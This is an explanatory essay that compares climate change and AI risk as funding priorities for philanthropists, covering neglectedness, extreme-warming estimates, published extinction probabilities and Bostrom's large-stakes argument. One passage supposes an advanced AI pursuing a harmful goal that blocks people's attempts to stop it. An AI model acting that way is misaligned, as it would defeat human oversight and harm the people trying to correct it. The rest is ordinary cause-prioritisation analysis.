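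They found that climate philanthropy was very unevenly spread. Heavy industry, which is hard to decarbonize, received around 2 per cent of it. Funding for clean electricity went almost entirely to renewables, with very little for nuclear power. About 45 per cent of the money was aimed at the United States and Europe, which they expected to produce at most 15 per cent of this century's emissions (elsewhere in the guide, they put it closer to 20 per cent). They did not think this focus on the United States and Europe was necessarily a mistake, because rich countries can develop technologies that everybody uses, but they thought it left gaps in places such as India and Southeast Asia.

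Second, they argue that the large sums already spent on climate change make it more attractive to funders, because there is more money to steer. Foundations gave roughly $2 billion to climate change in 2020, while the world was spending close to $1 trillion a year on it. If advocates could improve how governments and companies spend 1 per cent of that trillion, they would affect $10 billion, five times what foundations gave.

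Founders Pledge tried this after Joe Biden won the 2020 election, giving $400,000 to Carbon180, a group that campaigns for carbon removal. The later infrastructure law included $3.5 billion for machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air, in line with Carbon180's requests. If the grant raised the chance of that spending by 1 percentage point, it moved an expected $35 million of public money, or almost $90 for each dollar given. An increase of only about 1 in 9,000 would have been enough to move one public dollar per dollar given.

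Nobody can observe a change of 1 percentage point, or of 1 in 9,000, because the law passed only once and many people pushed for it. Ackva and colleagues claim only that Carbon180 plausibly had significant impact, and they planned a more rigorous review. Steering public money into carbon removal would also not be an achievement if carbon removal turned out to be a poor use of the $3.5 billion.

Founders Pledge later looked for more grants of the same kind in Washington, but concluded that the area was becoming crowded and that the important groups already had enough money for their short-term work. It turned to emerging economies and Europe instead. This is a problem for the leverage argument too, because it means that returns also diminish in advocacy, apparently quite fast.

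Sceptics can accept that all of these gaps exist and still doubt that they are a reason to enter the field. A problem that attracts vast attention is bound to attract some competent funders, who also look for gaps and should fund the best opportunities sooner or later. The argument for entering also seems to prove too much, since someone could make a similar case for education or homelessness, which are large fields where plenty of money surely goes to the wrong places.

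Founders Pledge argues that philanthropic money does not flow to wherever it does the most good. In *Robust to Risk*, Ackva, Yang and colleagues (2025) call philanthropy "far from an efficient market" and argue that donors follow fashion and their own politics. Their best evidence is that left-leaning and large mainstream environmental groups in the United States received at least ten times as much funding as right-of-centre ones. If most climate donors share the same biases, a new donor can predict what they will underfund.

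A donor who picks a climate charity at random should probably expect to achieve less per dollar than in a less crowded field. The sceptics' reply is weaker against the specific gaps that Founders Pledge names. Many of these involve technologies that environmental donors dislike, such as nuclear power, so those donors are unlikely to fill them quickly. Open Philanthropy had accepted similar reasoning when it singled out solar geoengineering, which traditional environmental funders had reportedly overlooked.

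Finding more such cases would have taken specialist staff, and Open Philanthropy had very few people. That is a reasonable excuse for not looking, but we can infer little from it about what a search would have found.

Donors could also find leverage in AI. AI research in 2016 was a large field with a lot of corporate money, most of it aimed at things other than safety. A donor who could turn a small part of that field towards safety would be doing for AI what Founders Pledge wants to do for climate. Leverage weakens the claim that crowded fields are bad bets, but it does not by itself make climate change a better bet than AI risk.

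### When early money achieves little

Assuming logarithmic returns gives absurd results for very small fields. It implies that an extra dollar in a field that spends $1,000 a year does 3,000 times as much good as one in a field that spends $3 million. But a field that small has no researchers, no meetings and nobody to hire. The first dollars probably achieve almost nothing, and returns rise for a while before they start to fall.

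Solar geoengineering had this problem in 2013, when hardly anyone was ready to take a grant. Solar power is an example of rising returns on a much larger scale. Early subsidies looked expensive for the energy they produced, but they helped make panels cheaper and better for later buyers. Ackva and colleagues cite an estimate that 32 per cent of the worldwide solar adoption that came from improved technical efficiency would not have happened without German subsidies.

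The best evidence that AI risk, unlike geoengineering, had enough researchers to use money well came from the Future of Life Institute's call for research proposals in early 2015. The institute planned to give out about $6 million, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*. About 300 applicants asked for a total of nearly $100 million. Open Philanthropy treated this response as one sign that useful work was possible. Researchers will apply for money on most subjects if somebody offers it, so certainly not all the proposals were good, but a shortage of willing applicants was evidently not the main obstacle.

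Spending can also be a misleading measure of effort. AI Impacts points out that a researcher who moved from a lightly funded nonprofit to OpenAI might cost about ten times as much without doing ten times as much good. Some of the growth in spending in 2016 came from such moves, so AI risk may have remained more neglected than its budget suggests.

Another difficulty is that a neglected field can become crowded later. In 2015 Open Philanthropy thought that the largest risks from AI were probably at least a couple of decades away. Other people might do the most important work once the danger was closer, making early efforts redundant. If early and late dollars were interchangeable, neglectedness would depend on all the money spent before the technology arrives, and a dollar in 2015 would lose most of its advantage. The staff had a reason to value early money apart from its scarcity. They argued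 that a mature research field takes years to build, so somebody has to start before the need is obvious.

### The gap in the 2020s

Both fields have grown a great deal since then. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that climate philanthropy totaled $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies roughly $450–750 million for AI safety.

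Coefficient Giving is not a neutral source. It is by far the biggest funder of AI safety, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, and it published the comparison to recruit more donors to the cause. However, ClimateWorks' *Climate Giving Surges 20% in 2023, Outpaces Growth in Global Philanthropy* (2024) supports the climate half of the estimate, with a range of $9.3–15.8 billion for the same year.

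The AI figure is harder to confirm. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* separately counts only $111.2 million in grants in 2024, of which $63.6 million came from Open Philanthropy, and that total includes some government money. On that count, climate philanthropy was between 80 and 135 times as large. Coefficient Giving may have used a broader definition of AI safety, or known about donors who don't publish their grants, but it did not publish a breakdown. If the lower tally is close to right, Coefficient Giving understated how neglected AI safety was, although a funder looking for donors might be expected to exaggerate it.

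A ratio of 20 would mean that AI risk has lost about four-fifths of its advantage in neglectedness since 2015, while a ratio around 100 would mean that the advantage has hardly changed. The comparison is rough because the older climate figure covers only American philanthropy.

Foundation giving to reduce emissions grew from $1.7 billion in 2019 to $4.8 billion in 2023, according to ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2024* (2024). ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that the total for 2024, including gifts from individuals, was $11.7–18.4 billion, or about 2.1 per cent of the world's philanthropy. ClimateWorks wants donors to give more to climate work, so it has no obvious reason to inflate these totals.

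Public money is still far larger than all of this. Climate finance for developing countries alone, including private investment that public money helped attract, passed $100 billion in 2024, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026). That is more than 130 times the highest figure for AI safety implied by Coefficient Giving's estimate.

Funding for solar geoengineering rose from under $6 million in 2020 to over $60 million in 2025, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Who Funds and Who Pays* (2026), which names Open Philanthropy among the steady funders. The foundation could put an amount on fewer than half of the payments it found and thinks the real total is at least three to four times higher. A tracker run by the nonprofit SRM360 had already found $112.1 million for 2020 to 2024, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. A donor applying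 the 2013 test today would find solar geoengineering less neglected than Open Philanthropy did, though its funding is still tiny compared with the rest of climate change.

AI safety has grown large enough to have neglected areas of its own. Coefficient Giving tells outside donors that it can usually find them AI grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI spending, partly because Good Ventures doesn't fund some promising groups, including certain conservative ones that work on AI policy. Founders Pledge says much the same about climate philanthropy.

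## How bad the worst cases were judged to be

Climate change already had many funders, but it could still have been the better choice if it had looked a hundred times worse than AI risk. For a funder looking for global catastrophic risks, the probable harm from each problem mattered less than how bad it could get and how likely the worst outcomes were. Climate change did look far worse in probable harm, because scientists were almost certain that warming would do great damage, while the harm from AI was speculative.

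### Why likely harm did not settle it

Open Philanthropy's staff concluded in a May 2013 review that unmitigated warming would do enormous harm. But *Climate Change Impacts* (2013), the part of the review covering the forecasts of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), also found that how well people would live in 2100 depended more on economic growth and adaptation than on how much the planet warmed.

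Hunger shows this most clearly. In 2000, about 824 million people in developing countries were at risk of it. In a scenario with fast growth, the models projected 108 million in 2080 without climate change and 136 million with it. In a scenario with slow growth and a fast-rising population, they projected almost 770 million without climate change and between 742 and 885 million with it. In the fast-growth world, warming puts another 28 million people at risk, which is a terrible harm. But the slow-growth world has about 660 million more people at risk even without any warming. (These models assumed that extra carbon dioxide would help crops grow, so they may make warming look too mild.)

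A hotter world in which most people are much richer than today would be worse than it needed to be, but humanity's long-term progress would continue. A donor who considered only the likely outcomes of climate change could reasonably treat it as one more cause of poverty and disease, and compare work on it with distributing malaria nets. Climate change counted as a global catastrophic risk only if the donor also considered the outcomes that the May review had set aside, such as runaway releases of methane.

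The staff had no comparable forecast of the likely harm from AI, but there was no obvious limit, short of extinction, to the damage if people lost control of an advanced system. AI risk looked very small when judged by likely harm, so it could compete with climate change only if the staff gave worst cases a lot of weight.

### The 2013 review of extreme warming

The staff returned to the worst climate outcomes that November, in GiveWell's *Extreme risks* (2013). They started with an estimate from the IPCC's 2007 report that, in its most fossil-fuel-intensive scenario, the world would "likely" be 2.4–6.4°C warmer by 2100 than its 1980–1999 average.

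The IPCC used "likely" for a probability above 66 per cent and "very likely" for one above 90 per cent. The staff therefore took the range to cover between 66 and 90 per cent of the possibilities, which leaves 10 to 34 per cent outside it. If half of that lies above the range, the chance of warming above 6.4°C is between 5 and 17 per cent. They settled on about 10 per cent and warned that the upper limit was highly uncertain.

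A 10 per cent chance deserves a lot of attention here because damage probably rises faster than temperature. Going from 3°C to 4°C should hurt more than going from 1°C to 2°C. Economists often assume that damage is proportional to the square of the warming, in which case:

expected damage = probability × warming²

- A certain 2°C: 1 × 2² = 4
- A 10 per cent chance of 6.4°C: 0.1 × 6.4² ≈ 4.1

So a one-in-ten chance of 6.4°C of warming is about as bad, in expectation, as a certain 2°C. The staff checked this against a version of the damage formula in economist William Nordhaus's well-known model. By that formula, 2°C reduces the world's welfare by 0.95 per cent and 6.4°C reduces it by 8.9 per cent, so a one-in-ten chance of 6.4°C is an expected loss of 0.89 per cent.

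A loss of 8.9 per cent seems oddly small for a world that hot, and the economist Martin Weitzman, whose work the staff relied on, thought so too. He wrote that "all damage functions are made up", and economists had fitted this one to warming of up to about 2.5°C. He guessed that 6°C of warming would reduce welfare by half and that 12°C would reduce it by 99 per cent. On that guess, a 10 per cent chance of 6°C means an expected loss of 5 per cent, more than five times the loss that Nordhaus's formula gives if 2°C is certain.

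The staff wrote that such outcomes "can dominate" estimates of the total harm. The squared formula alone doesn't give that result. The IPCC's central estimate for the same scenario was 4.0°C. If we simplify and give that a 90 per cent chance, with 6.4°C taking the other 10 per cent, the expected damage is 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × 41 = 18.5. The extreme outcome supplies about 22 per cent of the total, which is too much to ignore, but most of the harm still comes from the 4.0°C outcome. For extreme outcomes to dominate, damage must rise much more steeply with temperature, as in Weitzman's guess, or there must be a real chance of warming well beyond 6.4°C.

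Wagner and Zeckhauser (2018) explain in *Deep and persistent climate uncertainty* that scientists can rule out that adding carbon dioxide cools the planet, but can't set a similar upper limit on how much it warms it. The range of possible warming therefore extends further above the central estimate than below it, and the high end would be especially costly because costs rise steeply with warming. In *Tall tales and fat tails*, Calel, Stainforth and Dietz (2013) describe how the economic value of cutting emissions can depend on a small chance of extreme warming. They add that the path temperatures take matters more than the level at which they eventually settle.

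The most extreme warming estimates are somewhat less frightening because oceans absorb heat slowly. The full warming in the worst cases would take centuries, and Weitzman himself thought that 12°C would probably take millennia. People would have a long time to respond, although the harm would still matter to anyone who cares about the distant future.

The 10 per cent figure applied only to a scenario with very high emissions, so the overall chance of 6.4°C was lower. It was also out of date when GiveWell published it, because two months earlier the IPCC had given a likely range of 2.6–4.8°C for its new highest scenario. GiveWell's staff added a note about this but kept their conclusions. This was partly justified, because the new range left out uncertainty about how the natural carbon cycle would respond to warming.

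Ordinary cuts in emissions reduce the chance of extreme warming by more than they reduce the middle estimate, so the staff thought mainstream climate policy might also be the best protection against the worst cases. That pointed a funder who worried only about catastrophe to the most crowded part of climate philanthropy.

The review named two more specific options, solar geoengineering and research on extreme warming itself. According to interview notes published by GiveWell (2013), the climate scientist Kirsten Zickfeld was most worried about ice melting in Greenland and West Antarctica and methane escaping from Arctic permafrost. She considered research on such risks underfunded. The staff had no estimate of how much money this research received, so they could not apply the test that solar geoengineering had passed.

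### How the warming estimates have changed

The chance of extreme warming looks much smaller now than it did in 2013, partly because emissions have grown more slowly than in the worst scenarios and partly because scientists know more.

The main scientific change was in estimates of climate sensitivity, which is how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled from its pre-industrial level. If nothing else changed, a doubling would add about 1.2°C. But warming also changes clouds and water vapour, which makes the true figure higher and much harder to estimate. For about forty years, scientists put it between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, with a 1 in 6 chance that it was higher. In its Sixth Assessment, the IPCC narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4°C and put a 95 per cent probability on a value below 5°C. Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can, described this change in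 *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), a talk about how existential risks had changed since his book *The Precipice*. He added that emissions were clearly not following the highest of the IPCC's four older pathways, and were heading somewhere between the lowest two.

In 2013, GiveWell cited research suggesting that further observation might not narrow the uncertainty about climate sensitivity much. Its footnotes also mentioned two economists who disagreed, David Kelly and Zhuo Tan. They had calculated that scientists could reject the most extreme values in under a decade if the true sensitivity was moderate. The Sixth Assessment suggests that Kelly and Tan were closer to the truth.

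Estimates of total warming have fallen too. According to John Halstead's *Climate Change Longtermism* (2023), a report written for the movement, current policies once seemed likely to lead to 4°C of warming above pre-industrial levels, with more than a 10 per cent chance of 6°C. Halstead now puts the most likely figure at about 2.7°C, the chance of 4°C at about 5 per cent and the chance of 6°C at well below 1 per cent. But he thinks that if people burned all the fossil fuels there are, the most likely result would be 7°C, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C.

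The United Nations Environment Programme published similar estimates in October 2026. According to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), it projected warming by 2100 of up to 2.8°C under current policies, 2.6°C if countries carry out their pledges and about 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets. The Polish news site Geekweek (2026), covering the same report, gives a 10 per cent risk of more than 3.4°C but attributes the figure only to "experts".

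If that last figure is right, we can redo the 2013 example with it:

0.1 × 3.4² ≈ 1.2

The same 10 per cent tail now adds 1.2 units of expected damage instead of 4.1. The comparison is rough, because the old figure is based on very high emissions and the new one on current policies. The old figure also counts warming only from the late twentieth century, when the world had already warmed by about half a degree, so using the same baseline for both would widen the gap.

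The likely harm from climate change has fallen much less than the risk of the worst cases. The world is going to pass 1.5°C, and the new range for climate sensitivity makes both mild and extreme outcomes less likely. Climate change is now a somewhat weaker candidate for a funder who ranks problems by their worst cases, but about as strong as before for one who cares mainly about suffering this century. Open Philanthropy could not have known any of this in 2016, so the new estimates played no part in its decision, though they make it look better in hindsight.

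### Direct and indirect routes to extinction

Even 6°C of warming would not necessarily cause human extinction. Climate change could kill everyone directly only if heat, hunger or flooding became unsurvivable everywhere, and it is hard to describe how that would happen.

Of the effects of climate change, extreme heat comes closest to making the planet uninhabitable. GiveWell's 2013 review cited a study by the climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber, which found that at about 7°C of warming, small zones would begin to get too hot for the human body to shed its own heat. At 11–12°C, these zones would include most of the places where people live today. On the worst days, a few hours outside would kill even someone resting in the shade. The suffering would be immense, but this would take far more warming than is expected this century, and some cooler land would remain habitable.

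Rising seas would threaten the species even less, because most of the people they displaced would survive. The staff reported that a rise of 2 metres this century, which most scientists considered unlikely, might displace nearly 200 million people if nobody adapted and about 300,000 if people did. The climatologist James Hansen thought 5 metres was possible.

Halstead concludes that climate change is very unlikely to cause human extinction. 80,000 Hours agrees in its profile of climate change, and thinks that climate change adds to existential risk mainly by making other dangers worse, for instance by raising the chance of a war between major powers.

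The indirect routes are easier to imagine but much harder to measure. Drought might ruin harvests in several neighbouring countries at once. Food prices would rise, governments might fall, and many people would flee to countries with their own problems. If some of those countries had nuclear weapons, a famine could lead to nuclear war. Elmar Kriegler, one of the climate researchers GiveWell interviewed, thought failed states and conflict were possible results of extreme warming. But he also mentioned a study which found that disputes over water had rarely led to war, because diplomats usually settled them.

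Ord calls something that works like this a "risk factor", meaning that it raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without having to cause one itself. A problem can be a small risk and a large risk factor at the same time. Ord's estimates for the next hundred years are 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 30 for pandemics, which add up to about 13 per cent. If severe warming left governments so distracted and hostile to one another that both risks rose by a tenth, that would add about 1.3 percentage points to existential risk, or 13 times the 0.1 per cent that Ord gives for climate change.

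The expected increase depends heavily on how much warming it takes to do this kind of damage to governments. If it takes 4°C, and the chance of 4°C is 5 per cent, the expected increase is 0.05 × 1.3, or about 0.07 percentage points. If the 2.7°C that Halstead considers most likely is enough, the expected increase is close to the full 1.3 points. Nobody knows which is nearer the truth, and the assumed increase of a tenth is invented for the example.

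If the higher figure is right, cutting emissions would help with AI risk and pandemics, but only through a long chain of causes. A donor worried about those two risks could fund work on them directly. This is a strong reply if warming acts mainly through one or two risks that a funder can address directly, but it is weaker if warming makes governments worse at handling everything, including dangers nobody has thought of yet.

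The fullest argument on the other side is "Climate Endgame", a 2022 paper by Luke Kemp and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They argue that researchers have paid too little attention to warming of 3°C or more, given how likely it is, and that without more research nobody can confidently rule out the collapse of societies, or even extinction. Famine, extreme weather, conflict and disease could make one another worse, but most studies look at one kind of harm at a time. They proposed a research programme on these combinations and a special IPCC report on catastrophic climate change.

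Kemp and colleagues make a good case for more research, though they neither show nor claim to show that extinction is likely. Their argument is still awkward for Open Philanthropy because it closely resembles Berger's 2014 case for a rigorous assessment of AI risk. By the same reasoning, a funder in 2014 could have paid for research on the worst climate scenarios, which Zickfeld had already described as underfunded.

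Scientists understand a lot about what limits the damage from warming. The ocean takes centuries to heat up, people can move, and warming doesn't adapt to counter their efforts. By contrast, an AI system that pursued a harmful goal and was better than people at planning might be able to block their attempts to stop it or recover. In 2014, nobody could identify a physical limit on the damage that would do. This shows only that the worst case could be worse for AI, not how probable that case is.

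### The published probabilities

Open Philanthropy chose AI without any of the numbers that people now quote. In March 2015 it rated the risk from AI "high" and the risk from climate change "medium-high", which gives little reason to think it saw a hundredfold difference between them. By 2016 its staff had forecast when transformative AI might arrive, but that is different from estimating how likely it was to end in disaster.

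The best-known estimates come from *The Precipice*, published in March 2020, nearly four years after the decision. The table compares them with estimates from two later sources. The estimates don't all measure the same thing, since an existential catastrophe includes both extinction and permanent ruin that leaves survivors.

| Source | How they made the estimate | Outcome and period | Climate change | AI |
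|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | One philosopher's judgement | Existential catastrophe, next 100 years | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 10% (1 in 10) |
| Superforecasters in a tournament, 2022 | Median forecast | Human extinction by 2100 | No figure for man-made climate change | 0.38% |
| An effective altruism forum post, undated | One author's guess | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.1% | 50% |

Ord did not calculate his figures from a model. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that they should show "the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability". The hundredfold gap between his climate change and AI estimates is two orders of magnitude, so it is the kind of difference he meant the figures to show. In his 2024 talk, Ord said that the climate risk had gone down and that the picture for AI was mixed, but he gave no new numbers.

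Some critics thought Ord had set the AI figure far too high. *Critical review of The Precipice* reassesses his odds for AI and engineered pandemics, and considers the reply that even a much smaller risk would deserve more attention than it gets. The review argues that the figures still matter, because Ord's main thesis, that humanity is living through a period of uniquely high risk, depends on their being roughly right.

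The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, was an attempt to improve on one person's judgement. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it brought together experts on existential risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants made forecasts, explained them, and tried to change one another's minds, and they were offered money for persuading others.

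The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from all causes, at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. For a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 20 and 9 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at about 12 per cent, and the superforecasters put it at about 2 per cent.

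*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views over months of discussion. That makes it hard to know which group to believe.

There are good reasons to doubt both groups' forecasts. About 42 per cent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, so the experts were not a fully independent check on the movement's priorities. About half of the experts also dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years, and that skill may not carry over to predicting human extinction.

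Small probabilities are also hard to elicit. In a related survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in a million, gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's forecasters were probably less affected by the answer format, but nobody had tested this.

The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.074 per cent, close to Ord's 0.1 per cent for existential catastrophe. But their figure for AI, 0.38 per cent, was about 26 times lower than his. The tournament produced no figure for man-made climate change, so the nearest comparison is with Ord's 0.1 per cent. That makes AI about four times as dangerous as climate change, compared with 100 times using Ord's figures for both.

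A funder who ranked causes by existential risk did not need Ord's estimate to prefer AI in 2015. Judging AI's risk to be four times that of climate change would have been enough, if AI risk was about 100 times as neglected as climate philanthropy, doubling the money would have reduced either risk by the same proportion, and the funder left out whatever climate change adds to other risks. AI's combined advantage would then have been about 400 to 1, compared with 10,000 to 1 on Ord's odds.

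Newer guesses have not narrowed the range. In *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a contributor to the effective altruism forum who had compared several sets of forecasts put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 50 per cent from AI and 0.1 per cent from climate change. The contributor only weakly endorsed these figures, calling them "poorly-thought-out". The climate figure matches Ord's, while the AI figure is five times his and about 130 times the superforecasters' estimate for extinction.

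## Small probabilities and very large stakes

Whichever forecast of extinction is right, a single grant can change the risk only slightly. A donor might still prefer such a grant to one that is certain to save lives, on the grounds that extinction would be so bad that even a slight reduction in its probability is worth more. This argument doesn't fully explain why funders chose AI over climate change, because climate change might cause extinction too.

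### Bostrom's argument

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, gave the argument its best-known form. His 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* estimated that each century of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies would mean about 10³⁸ fewer lives, if people's minds could run on computers powered by stars.

Bostrom took this as a reason to be careful rather than to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny share of the possible total, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. According to the EA Forum wiki entry *astronomical waste*, people now typically use the phrase to mean the loss from extinction rather than from delay.

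Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, turned this into a general case for working on existential risk. Step by step, it goes roughly like this:

1. Human lives usually have positive value, and two similar lives have twice the value of one.
2. A life in the distant future counts for as much as a life now, even if the person will exist only because of choices that people have yet to make.
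3. Without an existential catastrophe, the number of future lives could be enormous.
4. An existential catastrophe would prevent or ruin nearly all of them.
5. The best action is the one with the highest expected value.
6. People can do things now that make such a catastrophe slightly less likely.
7. So doing those things can be worth more than a large and certain benefit, such as saving a billion lives.

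Bostrom gave several estimates of how much life the future could hold:

| Assumption | Possible future |
|---|---|
| A billion people on Earth for a billion years | 10¹⁶ lives |
| Biological humans on planets across the reachable universe | 10³⁴ years of life |
| Minds running on computers across the reachable universe | 10⁵⁴ years of life, or 10⁵² lives |

Even on the smallest estimate, 10¹⁶ future lives, an action that lowers existential risk by 1 in 100 million saves 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 100 million lives in expectation.

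Bostrom then repeated the calculation for minds running on computers. He gave the estimate of 10⁵² lives only a 1 per cent chance of being right, assumed a reduction in risk of 10⁻²⁰, and put the result at 10²⁰ lives. His own figures give 10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰, which is ten billion times as many. The slip makes no difference to his conclusion. That is a little worrying, because it means that checking the arithmetic does little to help readers decide whether to believe him.

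Bostrom proposed maximising the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, a rule he called "maxipok", but he described it as a rule of thumb at best. In a note, he acknowledged that philosophers had not resolved how to treat extremely small chances.

### When both problems could cause extinction

Bostrom compared existential risks with ordinary problems. His argument is much less useful for comparing two existential risks, which a donor choosing between AI and climate change also has to do.

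Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe is 0.5 per cent from AI and 0.1 per cent from climate change. The first figure is close to the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from AI, and the second is Ord's estimate for climate change. Suppose also that a grant can cut either risk by a thousandth of its current level, and that an existential catastrophe would kill everyone.

| | AI grant | Climate grant |
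|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the chance of catastrophe | 5 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected lives saved, counting the 7.4 billion people alive in 2016 | 37,000 | 7,400 |
| Expected lives saved, counting 10¹⁶ future people | 50 billion | 10 billion |

The AI grant is five times as good in both cases. If N is the number of lives at stake, then:

expected lives saved = risk × share of the risk removed × N

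AI ÷ climate = (0.005 × 0.001 × N) ÷ (0.001 × 0.001 × N) = 5

N cancels out of the comparison, so someone who expects humanity to fill the galaxy and someone who cares only about people alive today should rank these two grants the same way. The ranking depends on how likely each catastrophe is and how much of the risk each grant removes. If the climate grant removed six thousandths of its risk instead of one thousandth, it would beat the AI grant no matter how large the future is.

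### Where the size of the future matters

Most of the harm from climate change falls well short of extinction, and the example does not yet include it. Suppose the climate grant would also save 100,000 lives this century by reducing hunger and extreme heat, and the AI grant has no such side benefit.

If a donor counts only people alive in 2016, the climate grant now saves 107,400 lives and the AI grant 37,000. The AI grant still saves more lives if the donor counts 10¹⁶ future people, because the extra 100,000 lives barely reduce its lead of 40 billion.

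The two grants are equally good when N is 25 billion. That is a tiny future by Bostrom's standards, equal to everyone alive in 2016 plus about 125 years of births at 140 million a year, roughly the rate at the time. A donor who cares about the next few generations as much as this one could therefore prefer the AI grant without any view on whether humans will settle other galaxies. But the threshold rises with the number of lives the climate grant saves this century. If it saved 10 million, N would have to be 2.5 trillion.

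The size of the future also does not cancel out of the comparison between AI and climate change if the two catastrophes would have different aftermaths. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an essay from six months after Open Philanthropy's decision, is partly about the risk that some AI scenarios would create suffering on a very large scale. For someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering, a bigger future makes such a scenario worse, whereas a planet with no survivors contains no human suffering. That person has a reason to rank AI above climate change that grows with the size of the future, and does not need to believe that creating happy people is good.

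### How far Open Philanthropy relied on this

Open Philanthropy's staff appealed to large stakes without doing Bostrom's multiplication. In June 2014, Berger wrote that natural catastrophes such as asteroids had a low expected death toll, perhaps hundreds or thousands of people a year. He thought the case for working on global catastrophic risks came from new technologies and from very long-term effects, and that the value of preventing those effects depended on how much moral weight one gave to future generations. He didn't say how much weight he gave them. In his note to that post, Karnofsky called the stakes in AI "large enough to justify work in this area", even if the work was unlikely to succeed.

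In Open Philanthropy's May 2016 case for making AI a priority, Karnofsky called AI "something of an outlier" in importance, given that the staff were using "an expected-value framework" and were interested in unlikely outcomes with very large effects. He thought the stakes were so much higher than in any US policy cause they had examined that AI would still be more important after a discount for having only a 10 per cent chance of being relevant within 20 years.

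Neither post multiplies a probability by a number of future lives, and Karnofsky's comparison doesn't need that calculation. Multiplying a cause's importance by a 10 per cent probability makes it ten times smaller, so before that discount AI had to be more than ten times as important as the policy causes to outrank them. Karnofsky was comparing it with unlikely policy reforms worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Ten times that is several trillion dollars a year, or several per cent of the world economy in 2016. A change on the scale of the industrial revolution would easily exceed that amount within a few generations. A full comparison would also need the chance that the change goes badly and the chance that a grant helps, and Karnofsky left both to judgement.

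He compared AI with other possible upheavals, including worst-case climate change, by asking which were likely within about 20 years. Apart from pandemics and some loosely defined political and cultural shifts, he did not think most were much more likely than transformative AI. Comparing probabilities is the right way to rank catastrophes of similar size, but worst-case climate change is a disaster by definition, while he expected transformative AI to be good on the whole.

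Concern for the far future probably still influenced the staff, since they defined global catastrophic risks by their effect on humanity's long-term course. Karnofsky also wrote that the misuse of AI might permanently affect the world. Their publications don't show how much weight they gave this concern.

### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying tiny probabilities by huge stakes can lead to absurd decisions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, named the best-known example after the philosopher Blaise Pascal. Pascal had argued that the infinite reward of heaven made it sensible to bet on God's existence. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill a vast number of people. That number has more digits than there are atoms in the known universe.

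Nobody would believe the stranger, but a few symbols are enough to describe the number, and each added symbol increases the number far more than it reduces the story's plausibility. However small a probability the listener assigns, the stranger can name a number large enough to outweigh it. Yudkowsky worried that an AI that strictly followed expected value would pay. He thought paying was wrong but could not satisfactorily explain why. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* points out that the problem involves no infinities, so solving the puzzles about infinite value would not remove it.

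*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story as a dialogue in which Pascal is the victim. The mugger first offers to pay back the contents of the wallet many times over. Pascal refuses because he thinks a bigger promise is less likely to be kept. This defence is sensible because the mugger gains nothing by promising more if the probability of payment falls as fast as the reward rises.

So the mugger claims to have magic powers that would make any promise easy to keep. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return:

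10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days

Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

The mugger in Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* is harder to dismiss because he doesn't claim magical powers. He asks a stranger in a pub to buy him a pint, citing research on existential risk and a minute chance that an everyday action could affect humanity's future. If the future could contain 10⁵² lives, even a 1 in 10⁴⁵ chance that buying the drink prevents extinction would be worth 10 million lives in expectation. A donor who accepts Bostrom's largest figures without reservation has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't justify buying the drink.

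### Karnofsky's objection and his later reply

Karnofsky sided with the sceptics in this argument for years. In a June 2010 post (GiveWell, 2010), he accepted that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" but did not think the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, was a strong opportunity for donors.

He explained his distrust of large estimates in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Before seeing any estimate, a donor has some idea of how much good charities usually do. The estimate should change that idea by an amount that depends on how reliable the estimate is. If both the spread of charities and the error in the estimate follow a bell curve, the adjusted value is a weighted average:

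adjusted value = (prior ÷ s² + estimate ÷ e²) ÷ (1 ÷ s² + 1 ÷ e²)

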